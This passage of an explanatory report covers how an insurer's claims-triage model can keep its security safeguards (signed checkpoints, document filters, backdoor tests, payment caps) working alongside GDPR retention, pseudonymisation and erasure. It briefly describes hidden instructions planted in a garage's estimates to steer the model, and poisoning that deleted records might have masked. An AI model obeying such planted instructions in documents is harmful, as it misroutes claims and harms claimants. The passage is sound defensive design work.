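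A privacy setting can also switch off a security safeguard directly. Structured outputs, a feature that makes a model answer in a fixed format, could restrict a hosted claims model to the three queue names. But when an EFS customer uses its own encryption key, Anthropic turns this feature off for the Fable and Mythos models. The insurer would lose this limit on the model's output in exchange for control over its stored data. If someone noticed the change, the insurer could use its own software to reject anything except the three names.

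### Security logs that contain less personal data

The insurer can run its filter on a document in memory and log the result without storing the document. For each claim, the log might contain the time, the hash of the loaded checkpoint, a hash of each attachment, the filter's version and score, and the queue the model assigned. It would include all 60 of the garage's 0.4 scores but none of the claimants' letters.

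The filter may have missed an attack when it produced a stored verdict, and if the insurer later learns of a new kind of hidden instruction, it cannot search text that it has deleted. Insurers usually keep claim files for years to deal with disputes, so the security log can point to the file instead of copying it. The stored hash would show whether someone had changed an attachment. Investigators could then run the saved checkpoint on the original claim to see whether it makes the same decision.

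To recognise repeated attempts, the security team also has to know which claims come from the same person. It could replace each policy number with a pseudonym, a code that stands for the same person every time. A keyed hash would be a safer way to create these codes than an ordinary hash. With an ordinary hash, a computer can quickly hash all 100 million possible eight-digit policy numbers and find the one that matches. A keyed hash also uses a secret key, so someone without the key cannot carry out this search.

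If the privacy office holds the key, the security team can count suspicious claims per person without seeing names, and ask the office to identify someone only when there is a reason. The log remains personal data under the GDPR because the insurer can still reverse the pseudonyms. The insurer could change the key every month to prevent long-term profiles, but a fraudster who sent ten test claims over five months would look like five people with two claims each. It could keep the same garage codes for longer, since data about a company is not personal data under the GDPR, although a garage owned by a sole trader needs more care.

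Different records need different retention periods. The insurer might keep the list of checkpoints, signatures and approvals for five years, pseudonymised verdicts for one year, and the exact text the model received for 30 days. An alert would pause deletion of related records. These periods are examples, and the insurer would have to justify its own.

The records also need separate encryption keys. Some companies delete encrypted data by destroying its key, which makes every copy unreadable. If one key protected all the logs, the privacy office would also lose the record of which checkpoint was running when it deleted the claimants' text this way.

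Separating roles protects the logs from the company's own staff and from anyone who steals their passwords. The security team should be able to read verdicts but not change them, and the privacy office should not be able to delete evidence on its own. Companies can borrow from providers' review procedures. Microsoft's reviewers need a manager's approval for temporary access to flagged content, and Anthropic logs each time a reviewer reads retained data, in a record the reviewer cannot alter.

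### Erasure and new signatures

When a claimant successfully asks the insurer to erase a claim, the insurer may have to remove it from the training data as well as the claims database. NSA and its partners recommend that organisations sign their original training data and that whoever revises the data signs the new version. They also recommend a signed database that people can only add to, where feasible, but accept that organisations may need to delete old material.

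The insurer can meet both needs by storing the claims separately from the list of changes. In place of each claim, the list would contain a hash of the claim combined with a long random number. To erase a claim, the insurer deletes the claim and its random number. Nobody could then test guesses about the claim against the remaining hash, but the list would still show that the claim had existed, who removed it and when.

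Deleting a training record does not change a model that has already learned from it. Whether the erasure has to reach the weights depends partly on whether they contain the person's data. If it does, the insurer could proceed as follows:

1. The privacy office approves the request and gives it a reference number that does not identify the claimant.
2. An engineer removes the claim and signs the new version of the dataset.
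3. The engineers verify the original downloaded checkpoint and fine-tune it again on the revised data.
4. The security team repeats its tests, because removing records can activate poisoning that the removed records had masked.
5. An authorised person signs the new checkpoint with a new version number.
6. The servers accept the new version and reject the old one, even though the old signature is still mathematically valid.

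If an engineer instead edited the approved checkpoint directly, the signature check would fail and the model would stop loading. Someone under pressure to restore service might then switch the check off. The insurer can avoid this by including the new signature as a step in its erasure procedure.

The GDPR normally gives an organisation one month to act on a request. The insurer could collect requests and retrain every two weeks, which would leave about two weeks for training and testing. It could take longer over complex requests, but it would have to tell the claimant why.

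The old checkpoint is harder to deal with because the security team wants it as a backup and as evidence, but it may contain the erased claimant's data. Once the new model passes its tests, the insurer could delete the old checkpoint but keep that checkpoint's hash, signature and test results. If the insurer needed the old weights to establish or defend a legal claim, the GDPR might allow it to keep a restricted copy for that purpose.

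### Testing the insurer's safeguards for independence

The insurer can test whether each safeguard is independent of privacy settings by asking what happens to it when those settings change. In the table, "retention off" means the insurer stores nothing about a claim in its security logs after the model has processed it.

| Security safeguard | No personal data present | Retention off | A person's data erased | Privacy team's tools fail |
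|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check | Works | Works | Works once someone signs the new version | Works |
| Cap on payments without human approval | Works | Works | Works | Works |
| Document filter in memory | Works | Works, but leaves no record of its verdicts | Works | Fails if text reaches it only through a masking tool |
| Alerts based on many claims | Works | Fails | May lose part of a pattern | Fails if those tools create the pseudonyms |
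| Backdoor tests before release | Works | Works if the test cases are stored separately | Needs repeating on the new model | Works |
| Differential privacy used against poisoning | Works, unless someone drops it as unnecessary | Works | Needs a new training run | Fails if those tools add the noise |

Only the payment cap passes every test without extra work. The signature check comes close, because every new version needs a new signature, whatever the reason for the change. Alerts based on many claims depend most on privacy settings, which gives the two teams a reason to agree on a minimum log that neither can switch off alone.

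Several of the failures in the last column come from the way the insurer connects its tools. If the tool that masks names fails, the insurer could send new claims to staff until the tool works again, instead of letting the claims bypass the filter. If the pseudonym service fails, the logging software could encrypt each policy number with a public key from the privacy office. Only that office could decrypt the numbers, and it could later restore the links between claims.

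The table describes what should happen, so the insurer still has to check what actually happens. It could switch off each privacy tool in a test system, submit a document with a known hidden instruction, and see whether the filter blocks the document and an alert reaches the right person. The insurer should repeat this test when a provider changes its retention terms.

### Privacy controls in a security emergency

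Privacy controls should also stay in place during an attack. Suppose the insurer finds hidden instructions in several estimates from one garage. The security team wants to stop all deletion, reverse the pseudonyms and search every claimant's letters. The GDPR still applies during an emergency, so the insurer needs a way to grant only part of the request.

The insurer could pause deletion only for claims connected to the garage and end the pause after 30 days unless someone renews it. One person from each team could approve identifying the affected claimants. The investigators would get the garage's estimates but not the medical letters, which are unlikely to help them. The insurer would handle other claimants' erasure requests as usual. If an affected claimant asked for erasure, the insurer might be able to keep the evidence it needed for a legal claim against the garage.

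The limit on what the logs may be used for should remain in place throughout. Logs collected to investigate the garage could also show how quickly each claims handler works, and a manager might want to use them for performance reviews, which have nothing to do with the attack.

Zero retention with an outside provider may not apply in an emergency, since some providers reserve the right to keep flagged content. In other cases the customer decides whether to share content, as when OpenAI customers appeal a decision or support an investigation. The insurer should decide in advance who can approve sharing, because a claimant's letter cannot be recalled once it leaves the company.

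### Separate or joint programmes

Keeping the security and privacy programmes separate makes each team's responsibilities clear. The security team checks that the running model is the approved one, and the privacy office decides whether the insurer should hold a claimant's letter. No one can then mistake a successful privacy review for evidence that the model is unaltered. Separation also limits the damage from a single failure. If one administrator controlled the signing keys, the logs and the deletion tool, an intruder with that person's password could replace the checkpoint and erase the evidence.

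European regulators have enforced part of this separation. The GDPR requires some organisations, including those that process health data on a large scale, to appoint a data protection officer, whose other duties must not create a conflict of interest. EU guidelines say a head of IT may have such a conflict. In 2020 the Belgian data protection authority fined the telecoms company Proximus €50,000 because its data protection officer also ran its compliance, risk management and audit departments. A head of security who decides what to log would probably also have a conflict if appointed data protection officer.

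The argument for a joint programme is that many tools serve both security and privacy. Two teams that buy access controls, logs and encryption separately may pay twice and leave gaps between the products. A joint team would also be more likely to notice in advance that a new encryption key would disable structured outputs, or that a shorter retention period would remove the evidence for an alert.

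Anthropic's change of policy supports this argument. After Anthropic introduced 30-day retention for security reasons, many customers, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to use the affected models. The company designed EFS with more than 100 customers and announced it about three months after the retention rule took effect. Anthropic is describing its own product, so its account does not show how well EFS works, but consulting customers earlier might have avoided some of the disruption.

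Privacy and security teams that work together can also limit surveillance done in the name of security. The German retailer notebooksbilliger.de filmed employees for at least two years, partly, it said, to prevent theft. The data protection authority of Lower Saxony fined the company because it found that the company had no legal basis for such broad monitoring and had kept many recordings for 60 days. A privacy officer who works with the security team can review a monitoring plan before it starts and has a chance to prevent this, instead of perhaps learning about it from an employee's complaint.

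These cases show that both arrangements can prevent particular failures, but there seems to be little evidence about which one leads to fewer failures overall. For the insurer, separate responsibility with joint review of changes is probably the better choice. It is close to what the US Office of Management and Budget requires of federal agencies.

The security team and the privacy office would each make their own decisions, but neither could change a shared log, encryption key, retention period or training dataset without the other's review. If they disagreed, a senior manager outside both teams would decide and record the reason. During an attack, the security team could immediately pause deletion for the affected claims, and the privacy office would review the pause on the next working day. This would give the security team time to save evidence without letting it decide alone how long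 to keep people's data.
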